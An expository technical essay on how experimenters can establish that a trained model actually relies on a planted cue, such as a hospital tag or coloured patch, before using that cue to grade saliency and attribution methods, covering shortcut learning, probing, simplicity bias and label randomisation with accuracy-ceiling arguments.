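# Verifying that a trained model relies on a planted signal

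## Why a planted cue is not yet a known answer

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to a machine-learning model's output. In an image, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores drawn over the picture form a saliency map. In a text, the parts are words. People use these methods because a neural network computes its output using millions of numerical weights, and no single weight explains much.

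The usual worry is that a model gets right answers from the wrong features. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from different hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking X-rays by hospital alone, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A separate network correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. A pneumonia detector could therefore perform well by using the token to identify the hospital, without detecting pneumonia.

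A saliency map should expose such a detector by highlighting the token, but whether it does is an open question for each method. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that attribution methods compute mathematical properties of the model, which are not direct measures of "importance". The gradient method, for instance, measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. SHAP treats the features as players in a game and credits each with a share of the result. Researchers still have to show that high scores go to the features the model uses, and for that they need cases where the right answer is known.

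Natural data almost never come with a known answer about which features a network used. If engineers already had that answer, they would not need the explanation method. Human judgement does not supply it either. A radiologist may point to a lesion while the network reaches the same diagnosis from a watermark, and a map that highlights the watermark would then be correct but look absurd. In MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, Booth adds that a network may classify by something people cannot perceive, such as an image's resolution, and that "it is also impossible to understand our datasets that well."

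So researchers make their own cases by planting a cue, a feature that they add to the data, such as a watermark or a special word, and link to the label. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all pre-puberty patients in a task of estimating bone age. *Cluster Paths* (2025), which studies a technique for interpreting networks, uses a coloured patch on pictures of cats and dogs. The experimenter trains a model on the altered data and then grades attribution methods by whether they pick out the cue. Zhou and colleagues add up the absolute attribution scores inside the cue's region and divide by the sum over the whole image. If the model uses only the cue, the result should be close to 1.

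A planted cue is a known answer only if the model uses it. The experimenter knows the cue is in the data because she put it there, but that doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Predicting, encoding and relying

A model relies on a cue if changing the cue, with the rest of the input held fixed, changes the model's outputs. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), experimenters added a patch to training photographs of sheep, and the trained model then frequently classified sheep without the patch as cows. This is good evidence of reliance, though the definition calls for the slightly stricter test of comparing the same photograph with and without the patch.

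Reliance can also come in degrees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a measure of it as a ratio:

model reliance = expected loss with the feature scrambled ÷ expected loss without scrambling

Loss is a number that grows with the model's errors. Scrambling a feature means replacing its value in each example with the value from another example drawn independently, so that the feature keeps its usual distribution but carries no information about the outcome. The measure is the loss after scrambling divided by the loss before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. The measure tracks the effect on the model's performance, which is a little narrower than the effect on its outputs. The ratio is also undefined when loss is a simple count of mistakes and the model makes none, because the original loss is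 then zero, which is a problem for planted cues.

A model does not necessarily rely on a cue just because the cue predicts the label or the model's internal state encodes it, though people often infer reliance from either fact.

One can establish from the data alone, before any model exists, whether a cue predicts the label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same task of deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten surface patterns that predicted the label. They then had a language model rewrite examples to delete a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and recorded how the classifiers' probabilities changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and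 "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten, yet neither model passed the test for relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the rewriting is imperfect, since an edit to a sentence cannot hold all its other properties fixed. Still, the two models relied on different numbers of patterns despite having the same training data, so studying the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

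Conversely, a model can depend on a signal that predicts nothing. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a white border added to images at random, which could affect a model's output and make it less accurate.

Encoding concerns the model's internal state. As an input passes through a network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called activations. Researchers train a second, usually much smaller classifier, called a probe, to read some property from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise treats a probe as a measure of available information, not of causal use.

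Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this directly in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on a version of the two-sentence task in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. For one simple type of model, a probe recovered tense with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word representations the models started with. When the models learned them from scratch, accuracy fell to about 61%, still above chance.

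Ravichander and colleagues then used an artificial task that comes close to a planted cue. The inputs were pairs of strings of letters, and the right answer was "entailed" if both strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In one version, they inserted a *c* into half the strings at random. The *c* was useless for the task, but a probe still detected it at well above chance. In another version, they inserted the *c* into both strings whenever the answer was "entailed", so a model could solve the task using either the first letters or the *c*. The probe detected the *c* here too, but because it also does so when the *c* is useless, this result does not show which solution the model had learned.

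The same question arises for chest X-ray models. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a model may encode traits such as race or sex, and that it remained unclear how to establish whether it uses them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, froze six large pretrained image networks and trained simple linear classifiers on their activations to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. A probe could read a patient's sex from the activations with an AUC of 0.942. Yet when Kim and colleagues subtracted the linear trace of sex and retrained the classifiers, detection of the findings fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to detect from the activations (AUC 0.774), but removing its linear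 trace lowered detection of the findings by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 patient attributes.

These figures are limited because the subtraction removes only what a linear formula can capture, and a more flexible probe still recovered sex afterwards, with an AUC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues therefore call their measure linear and associational, and do not present it as proof of what causes the output. The figures are still enough to show that we can't infer that a model uses a signal heavily just because the signal is easy to read.

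If the output depends on a tag, some trace of the tag must pass through the network, so a complete absence of any trace would rule out reliance. A failed probe does not establish this absence, because the probe may be too weak to detect a trace.

### Four rules with the same score

Suppose an experimenter places a hospital tag on every X-ray that shows a lesion and on no others. An X-ray's correct label is "positive" if it shows a lesion. She trains four models, and unknown to her, each learns a different rule. She then tests them on new X-rays prepared in the same way, so each one has either both a lesion and a tag or neither.

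| Rule the model follows | X-ray with lesion and tag | X-ray with neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive if tag | positive | negative | 100% |
| Positive if lesion | positive | negative | 100% |
| Positive if tag OR lesion | positive | negative | 100% |
| Positive if tag AND lesion | positive | negative | 100% |

The rows are identical, and a larger test set would not distinguish the rules. The rules disagree only about X-rays that have only a tag or only a lesion, and ordinary test data contain neither.

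These four rules are the only candidates if the verdict is yes or no and depends only on the tag and the lesion. Two yes-or-no features make four possible kinds of X-ray. A model with a perfect score must give the correct verdict on the two kinds that occur, but it could give either verdict on each of the other two, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 possible rules. Only one of them, "positive if lesion", does not depend on the tag.

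A real network has many more possible solutions than this. Its outputs are graded probabilities, and it could use one corner of the tag, or the tag on some X-rays and the lesion on others. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" when many equally accurate models use different information. It also occurs in planted data. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge, and trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on the training data while ignoring the objects in the centre.

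Suppose the experimenter assumes the tag rule, but her model in fact follows the lesion rule. She compares two attribution methods. The first puts 95% of its scores on the lesion and 5% on the tag, and the second does the reverse. She grades each method by the share it puts on the tag, so the first gets 0.05 and the second 0.95. She has ranked the wrong explanation above the correct one, and a hospital that relied on her results would choose the method that misdescribes the model. If the model follows one of the two combined rules, the ranking isn't simply reversed, but she still penalises a method for giving the lesion any credit, even though both the tag and the lesion matter to the rule.

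Attribution methods seem to be prone to indicating that a planted signal matters even when the model hardly uses it. Adebayo and colleagues found this tendency in several methods, which they applied to models they had checked and found to have almost no dependence on the signal. In an experiment that assumes the model relies on the signal, such a false alarm counts as a success.

The harsh results in this field depend on the same assumption, that the models used the planted cue and little else. Zhou and colleagues found that no saliency method consistently placed nearly all of its scores on the cue, and that even the best, SHAP, averaged 69%. If the models used other features, some of the remaining 31% might be accurate rather than an error by the method.

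Researchers have taken four views of how to know that a trained model relies on a planted cue. The first is that the cue only has to predict the label perfectly, because training will then lead the model to use it. *Cluster Paths* takes this view, stating that a model trained on the patched cats and dogs "should rely on patch color". Zhou and colleagues hold that the data must leave no other way to predict the label, so they randomly reassign some or all of the original labels before adding the cue. Adebayo and colleagues measure the trained model's reliance by adding the cue to inputs that lack it and counting how often the prediction switches to the cue's class. Zhang and colleagues hold that training can't guarantee reliance on the cue, so the experimenter has to set the weights by hand.

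## The view that a perfectly predictive cue will be used

The argument for this view is that training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss on the training examples, and a planted cue that always predicts the label can bring that loss close to zero by itself. If the cue is also easy to extract, as a coloured patch in a fixed corner seems to be, the network should learn it early, while it is still bad at telling cats from dogs. Once the network relies on the patch, it makes few errors, so little in the training pushes it to learn anything harder.

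Researchers have good evidence that networks favour features that are easy to learn, but much less evidence that a given planted cue is easier to learn than all the other predictive features in the input.

### Networks favour easy features

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which cue a network uses when it could use any of several. They trained networks on images of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation all varied together, so any one of these features was enough for 100% accuracy. With three classes, for instance, every object in one class might be a small red square at one angle. They then tested the networks on every combination of features, including large red triangles and small blue squares, and counted how often the prediction matched each feature. A network that follows only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3%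 for each of the others, because colour agrees with any other feature in a third of the combinations.

They trained three quite different designs: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a Vision Transformer. Colour scored near 100% in all three. In the fully connected network and the transformer, the other features scored 33.3%, so those networks used only colour. ResNet20 also used size, shape and orientation to some extent. Ten runs from different random starting weights gave similar results.

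Their explanation is that simple rules are more common. They looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn the labels from each feature alone, with a training error under 1%. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This is also the order in which ResNet20 favoured the features. Scimeca and colleagues connect it to an earlier theoretical result about networks with randomly chosen weights:

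probability of computing the function *f* ≲ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest description of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants, with *a* positive. The bound falls exponentially as the function gets more complex. So among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that use colour should far outnumber those that use orientation, and training is more likely to end at one that uses colour.

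*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that tests in which features disagree measure which cue dominates under disagreement, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used a test without that limit. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class always had a zero and a car, and the other always had a one and a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. When Shah and colleagues scrambled the photographs, so that cars and trucks appeared at random, the accuracy did not change and the networks' scores for the classes stayed practically the same. When they scrambled the digits, the scores became uninformative. The photographs alone were still informative enough for GoogLeNet, one of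 the four designs, to reach 95.4% accuracy at telling cars from trucks.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a small network with one hidden layer of *k* units. Its inputs have *d* coordinates. A single cut separates the classes along one coordinate. Along another, one class lies on both sides of the other, so separating them takes two cuts. The remaining coordinates are noise. After training, the weights on the one-cut coordinate have a size of about 2/√*k*, while those on the two-cut coordinate have barely moved from their tiny starting values. The ratio between them is about √*d*, ignoring logarithmic factors. In an experiment with similar data, a trained network relied only on the one easy feature even though 249 hard features were also perfectly predictive.

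More recently, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested planted cues directly in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a texture over photographs from ten classes and varied how reliably the texture matched the class. They then ran what amounts to a swap test, giving each photograph the texture of another class. In one set of experiments, they trained simple classifiers on fixed features, taken mostly from pretrained networks. When the texture had matched the class only at chance level in training, the classifiers followed the object in 56.9% of the swapped images and the texture in 4.9%. When the texture had matched every time, they followed the object in 11.4% and the texture in 85.5%.

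So a perfect match has a large effect, but its size depends on the experimenter's other choices. In every row of the table below except the digits, the texture predicted the label perfectly throughout training. For the digits, it did so in a first stage, which was followed by further training on data that also favoured the texture. The remaining predictions were for some third class.

| Model and images | Followed the object | Followed the texture |
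|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained from scratch, photographs, medium overlay | 0% | 100% |
| Classifiers on fixed features, photographs, strong overlay | 7.8% | 90.3% |
| Classifiers on fixed features, photographs, medium overlay | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| Classifiers on fixed features, photographs, faint overlay | 28.2% | 60.3% |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 3.2% | 90.1% |
| Small attention-based network, digits | 48.0% | 40.1% |

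The top row supports the view as strongly as any result could. In the bottom row, the network followed the digit more often than it followed a texture that had been perfectly predictive in the first stage. The classifiers in the third row scored 100% on ordinary test images, so nobody could have told from their accuracy that they would classify about one in nine swapped images by the object.

### A perfect cue can lose

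In the experiment with digits and photographs, both halves of the image predicted the label perfectly. If the task had been to read the digits and an experimenter had planted the cars and trucks as a cue, the networks would not have used that cue, even though it was always right. The experiments that best support the preference for easy features are therefore also counterexamples to the claim that a perfect cue will be used, because in each one the networks use one perfect cue and leave at least one other unused.

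A network can even rely on an imperfect cue instead of a perfect one. Shah and colleagues built data with an easy feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy and several hard features that each allowed 100%. The same networks reached 100% when trained on the hard features alone, so those features were learnable. With the easy feature present, test accuracy stopped at about 95%, and scrambling that feature reduced it to 50%, which is chance level. Varying the learning rate and other training settings did not change this.

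In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found the same trade-off in a different task. Their inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string encoded an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other half encoded a hard feature, which depends on a combination of digits that no linear layer can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy feature matched it, and measured the network's reliance on each feature by making the other uninformative. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

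They also trained image networks on coloured, textured shapes in which two features predicted the label perfectly. A probe could read colour from the trained networks more easily than shape, and shape more easily than texture. This evidence is weaker, because they did not measure which features changed the network's output. When paired with colour, shape was even harder to read from some layers of the trained network than from an untrained one. Hermann and Lampinen conclude that "practitioners should not assume that label-relevant features will be used".

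### Judging in advance which feature is easy

Someone who holds the view can partly defend it by answering that experimenters plant easy cues, such as a coloured patch, rather than hard ones, such as a photograph of a truck. But what looks easy to a person may not be easy for a network. Zhou and colleagues point out in their appendix that networks have their own biases, for example towards texture, so an experimenter can't trust them to pick up a feature just because she finds it obvious. The cue also has to be easier than the particular features it competes with.

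Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (availability), which the view tends to conflate. They made pictures containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class, and varied their sizes. When both colours were right 90% of the time, a ResNet18 relied more on the larger object, and more so as the difference in size grew. With the availability ratio fixed at four in favour of the circle, the network relied more on the circle even when its colour was less reliable than the square's.

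They also derived a rule for a very wide network with one hidden layer, using several approximations. Let *a* be the strength with which a feature appears in the input, and let μ be the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the classes, measured in standard deviations. A larger μ means higher predictivity. For two features, the difference in the network's sensitivity to them has the same sign as

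*a*₁²μ₁² − *a*₂²μ₂²

The network is thus more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of strength and separation (μ). A feature that is right 99.9% of the time has a μ of about 3.09, and one that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28. Taken literally, the rule implies that the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is about 2.4 times as strong. The rule does not apply to a perfect cue, which would need an infinite μ, but the 95% feature in Shah and colleagues' data shows that being perfectly predictive does not always ensure that a cue is used.

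Networks may therefore overlook small watermarks and corner patches, which cover few pixels while the animal or organ fills much of the picture. Size is not the only factor, since Hermann and colleagues also cite work in which networks classified images by individual telltale pixels, but it is a reason not to treat planted cues as interchangeable. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a benchmark with three versions of a planted cue on pictures of clothing: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a background that matches the class, and a colour cast over the full image. These cues occupy very different amounts of the image, and a network could well rely on them to different degrees.

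Experimenters have no agreed scale for ranking a cue's simplicity before training. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several incompatible definitions of a "simple" feature in this literature, including one that a network with fewer parameters can learn, one that varies slowly across inputs, and one that a linear probe can read before training. Hermann and Lampinen found that training favoured the features that were easiest to read from their untrained networks, so they recommend the probe as a test that takes little compute, though it can only predict which features a trained model will use.

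The ranking can also depend on the data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), networks relied on different features depending on how many training examples they had, and moved gradually from one feature to another. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) gives the view some support, because a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose. But it also examined two shortcuts in a set of bird photographs, and early in training the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly.

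### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

These competition studies used artificial images or deliberately matched features. Three earlier studies planted cues to test explanation methods, and each also collected some evidence of what the trained networks used.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. With no noise, every cab had the word "cab" under it. With 30% noise, each correct caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit". They trained four networks at different noise levels, up to 100%. They then tested each network on photographs without captions, instead of assuming that it had learned to read them. They reasoned that accuracy would stay high if the network classified by the picture and fall if it used the caption.

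The answer differed by class. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, so the networks that had seen reliable captions depended on them more. For cabs, accuracy without captions was high at every noise level, including zero, so the network relied on the picture even when the captions were always correct. The same network, trained on perfectly reliable captions for both classes, therefore relied on them more for cucumbers than for cabs. Cabs may be easy to recognise, perhaps by their colour, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

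High accuracy without captions shows that the picture alone was enough. The caption may still have influenced the model when it was present, so Kim and colleagues call their result an approximate ground truth.

They then showed saliency maps from two of the networks to 50 people, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. Overall, people correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For cabs and the network trained on perfect captions, they wrongly judged from the maps that the caption mattered more. An experimenter who assumed that the network must use a perfect caption would have marked those maps as correct.

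### A dog in the bamboo forest

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects out of one collection of photographs and pasted them into scenes from another. They used ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 pairs. Because every object appeared equally often in every scene, neither gave any information about the other. They then trained two networks on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

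| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. The object classifier fell to about that level without the object and improved slightly without the scene. The scene classifier showed the reverse pattern. This is strong evidence of which cue each network relies on, but the crossed design largely explains the result. Only the object predicts the object label in these images, so the experiment never tested a perfectly predictive cue against another useful one.

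In Yang and Kim's other experiment, the network did have another cue it could use, the scene itself. They trained networks to name scenes and pasted a dog into every image of a bamboo forest. They varied how many of the other scenes also had dogs, and in one version none did, so an image had a dog if and only if it showed a bamboo forest. If a network had to use a perfect cue, and use it alone, removing the dog should have made it fail on bamboo forests. Accuracy on that class fell from 97% to 78%. The drop of 19 percentage points shows that the dog mattered, but the network could still recognize roughly four in five bamboo forests from the scene alone.

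A likely reason is that the dog identified only one of the ten classes. The network still had to learn to recognise scenes to tell the other nine apart, such as bedrooms from cornfields, and what it learned could also identify bamboo forests. With only two classes, a cue that marks one of them would be enough to separate them, and the network would not need to learn from the original content.

Zhou and colleagues object that a network classifying backgrounds in Yang and Kim's benchmark could rely on the background alone, however well the pasted object predicts the label. The 19-point drop suggests that this network did not rely on the background alone, but the objection still applies to any experiment that shows only that the object and the label are correlated. Yang and Kim compared networks, and expected an attribution method to give the dog more weight in a network that depended on it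 more. This is a more modest claim than that the dog was the right answer.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used the two-class version of this design in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, two years before their experiments with hospital tags. They placed every bird on a background of sky and every dog on a background of bamboo forest, then trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested the network on backgrounds with no animal, it classified 97% of them according to the planted link, with sky labeled as bird and bamboo forest as dog. They concluded that the network had learned the spurious association, and the evidence supports that.

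The next step is harder to justify. To grade 15 attribution methods, Adebayo and colleagues drew an ideal map that put all the importance on the background. For each method, they also made a second version, weighting the ideal map by the scores that the method gave to the background when no animal was there. They compared each method's maps with both versions, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. Against the unweighted map, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of the gradient method scored below 0.08. Against the weighted map, all 15 scored at least 0.78, and those two variants ranked first, with 0.89 and 0.98. The ranking therefore depended on which map was treated as correct, and both maps relied on the assumption that the model did not use the animal.

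Zhou and colleagues checked that assumption by training a model on the same data. The model achieved high accuracy on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on the two together, which shows that training on these data can produce a network that recognises both. However, Zhou and colleagues give no figures and may not have tested the network that Adebayo and colleagues graded, so the result does not establish what that network did.

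The 97% result doesn't rule out that the network also uses the animal. A network with an OR rule, which answers "bird" if it detects either sky or a bird, would pass a test on empty skies just as well as one that detects only sky. To find out whether the animal matters, one has to change the animal. The animals also weren't obviously difficult to recognize, since the same design of network had reached 94% on the original photographs, without planted backgrounds. If a network uses both the sky and the animal, the ideal map is wrong.

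### How much to expect from ease and perfect prediction

A network trained from scratch will probably rely at least somewhat on a cue that is large, plain and sufficient for the whole task, and heavy reliance is quite likely. Park and colleagues' convolutional networks followed such a cue in every swapped image, and colour had almost the same effect in Scimeca and colleagues' work. Reliance is less likely when the cue is faint or small, when it marks only one class among many, or when the original content is easy to recognise.

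Training's preference for some features never guarantees which one a network will use, because the training loss does not distinguish between rules that fit the data equally well. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks to rely on orientation, the feature that ordinary training disfavoured most, by using images where only orientation predicted the label. On the original data, where every feature predicted the label, such a network did as well as one that used colour. The researchers could even move gradually from the weights of one network to those of the other, keeping the loss on the original data near zero while the network's reliance switched from colour to orientation. Other procedures can also reach the less favoured solutions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the stacked digits and photographs and found networks that do use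 the photographs.

An experimenter rarely knows every feature that competes with her cue. Scimeca and colleagues also ran their test on photographs of faces, with age, gender and ethnicity each predicting the label perfectly. The networks relied more on ethnicity than on age or gender, but none of the three features fully explained their accuracy on the training combinations. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks had found another cue that nobody had labelled. If that can happen when researchers choose the features themselves, it can happen in a set of X-rays. This is the main reason to weaken the original content by reassigning labels, which does not require listing the competing features or ranking them by how easy they are to learn.

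## The view that the data must leave no other route to the label

Before planting a cue, Zhou and colleagues change the labels so that the original content of the inputs predicts the new labels poorly or not at all. If a network then does well on new inputs, it must be using the cue, because the rest of the input does not contain enough information to predict the labels. This approach does not require guessing which feature a network will learn most easily.

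For a task with two classes, such as telling gulls from terns, the procedure has three steps.

1. For each photograph, keep the original label with probability *r*, and otherwise replace it with the label of the other class. Each photograph gets its own random draw.
2. Plant the cue that goes with the new label. For example, put a red square on every photograph now labelled "gull" and a blue square on every photograph now labelled "tern", whichever bird it shows.
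3. Train a network on some of these pictures and measure its accuracy on the rest.

With *r* = 1, every label stays as it was, as in the ordinary planted-cue experiment, where the birds may predict the labels as well as the squares do. With *r* = 0.5, a coin toss decides every label, regardless of the bird.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) had already combined random labels with a planted signal for another purpose, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They gave each image in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, a random new label, then altered its pixels very slightly so that an existing network classified it as the new label. People could hardly see the alterations, so the labels looked wrong to them. A new network trained on these images still scored 63.3% on ordinary test images with their true labels, compared with 10% for guessing. The random labels had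 no connection with the original images, so the network must have learned from the alterations.

### The ceiling without the cue

Consider a network that ignores the squares, so that its answer depends only on the photograph underneath. For any photograph, this answer either matches the original label or does not. If it matches, it is correct with probability *r*, the chance that the label stayed the same. If it does not match, it is correct with probability 1 − *r*. No answer to any photograph can do better than the larger of the two:

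ceiling without the cue = max(*r*, 1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.7, a network that recognises every bird and ignores the squares will be right 70% of the time. With *r* = 0.3, it can also reach 70% by giving the opposite answer for every bird. Without the squares, a network's maximum accuracy is lowest at *r* = 0.5, where it is 50%. Changing every label doesn't help, because with *r* = 0 the network can reach 100% by always giving the opposite answer.

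In a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the visible content of the images still predicted the new labels, because all images of one class were moved to the same other class. The trained network scored 43.7% on ordinary images, so it had learned something from the alterations anyway. They could know this only from that score, since a network could have done well on the altered data by using the visible content alone.

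If changing the square never changed the network's answer to any photograph, its answers would depend on the photograph alone, and its expected accuracy could not exceed the ceiling. So if its expected accuracy does exceed the ceiling, changing the square must change some of its answers, which is what it means to rely on the square.

The argument covers competing features that nobody has thought of, as well as known ones like beaks and feathers, because the random draw in the first step uses only the photograph's original label. It also doesn't assume that networks tend to learn easy features. Making the planted feature obvious only makes training more likely to succeed, though MIT News describes the feature as so obvious that the network has to focus on it. A network that reached 95% using a cue people could barely see would provide the same proof.

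With more than two classes, the experimenter needs a table of probabilities. Let *R*ᵢⱼ be the probability that an input from original class *i* receives the new label *j*, and let πᵢ be the share of inputs that come from class *i*. A network that ignores the cue can do no better than to recognise the original class and give the new label that is most common for it:

ceiling without the cue = Σᵢ πᵢ maxⱼ *R*ᵢⱼ

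If every new label is equally likely regardless of the original class, the ceiling for *K* classes is 1/*K*, or 10% for ten classes. If the experimenter keeps half of the labels and reassigns the rest evenly among the other nine classes, the ceiling is 50%.

Accuracy above the ceiling shows that the network uses the planted change, but not which aspect of it. Ilyas and colleagues faced this problem because they wanted to show that networks learn from patterns people cannot see. Pushing an image's pixels towards a class may also slightly strengthen visible features of that class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis that found a little of this leakage. Similarly, if the planted signal is a coloured square, the network might depend on its hue, its brightness or a single corner.

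### Why the test images must be new

The ceiling does not apply to the training images, because a network can memorise them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and planted no cue. An Inception network still learned the assigned labels for 100% of its training images. It scored 9.78% on test images, close to guessing. The researchers repeated the experiment with about a million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and the network learned 95.2% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, networks could fit random labels even when random pixels replaced the photographs.

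A network trained on gulls and terns could therefore score 100% on its training pictures without using the squares. Memorised labels do not help with new pictures because, as the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, random training labels have no statistical relationship to random test labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the same networks also fit real labels almost perfectly and then do well on new images. Because the training score is close to 100% in both cases, it can't show whether a network has memorised its labels.

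The test labels also have to come from their own random draws. Suppose the experimenter relabels her photographs, makes several cropped copies of each, and only then divides the pictures into a training set and a test set. Copies of the same photograph could end up in both sets with the same random label, and a network could label a test copy correctly by matching the bird to one in the training set. She can avoid this by dividing the photographs first.

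MIT News quotes Zhou as saying that "any model achieving really high confidence has to focus on that colored rectangle". The proof requires high accuracy on new images rather than high confidence. A network can be confident because it has memorised its training data, and it can also be confident when it is wrong.

### Ruling out luck

The ceiling limits expected accuracy, meaning the average over an unlimited supply of new pictures. On a real test set, a network that ignores the cue could exceed it by luck. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in a series of independent trials. Let *c* be the ceiling and *n* the number of test pictures. The probability that a network at the ceiling gets at least *k* of them right is

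Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(*n*, *j*) *c*ʲ (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* pictures from *n*.

Suppose a network gets 190 of 200 test pictures right. With *r* = 0.5, the chance that a network ignoring the cue would do this well is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. With *r* = 0.9, a network ignoring the cue can average at most 180 right, by recognising every bird. Its chance of getting at least 190 is then about 0.008. This is small for one network, but an experimenter who trained 100 such networks could expect about one of them to score that high.

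A larger test set would help with *r* = 0.9, since measured accuracy varies less by chance over more pictures. It would not change how far the network's expected accuracy is above the ceiling, which determines how strongly the network must respond to the cue.

### What must happen when the cue changes

An experimenter who knows a network's accuracy and the ceiling can partly predict what will happen if she alters the cue in the test pictures. The two results below are mathematical derivations, not experimental findings.

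In the first, she redraws the cue at random for each test picture, so that the square no longer has any connection with the label. Let *p* be the network's expected accuracy before this change and *c* the ceiling. If she gave every picture a red square, the network's answers could vary only with the photograph, and its expected accuracy could be at most *c*. The same is true if she gave every picture a blue square. A random mixture of red and blue is an average of these two cases, so the accuracy is still at most *c*. Therefore:

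drop in accuracy ≥ *p* − *c*

A network with an expected accuracy of 95% must lose at least 45 percentage points if *r* = 0.5, but only 5 points if *r* = 0.9.

The second result concerns a swap test. Assume that *r* = 0.5 and that red and blue squares are equally common. The experimenter takes a test picture labelled "gull", which has a red square, and replaces the square with a blue one, working from the original photograph so that no trace of the red square remains. The new picture is statistically just like an ordinary picture labelled "tern", because with *r* = 0.5 every bird is equally likely to get either square. A network with an expected accuracy of 95% will therefore answer "tern" for 95% of such pictures, and "gull" for 95% of pictures swapped from blue to red. These answers all count as mistakes because the experimenter marks them by the labels from before the swap. A network with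 an expected accuracy of 95% or more can therefore score at most 5% on the swapped pictures.

This result depends on the coin toss. With *r* = 0.9, a network with the same accuracy could score up to 45% after the swap by following the bird in half the pictures where the bird and the square disagree.

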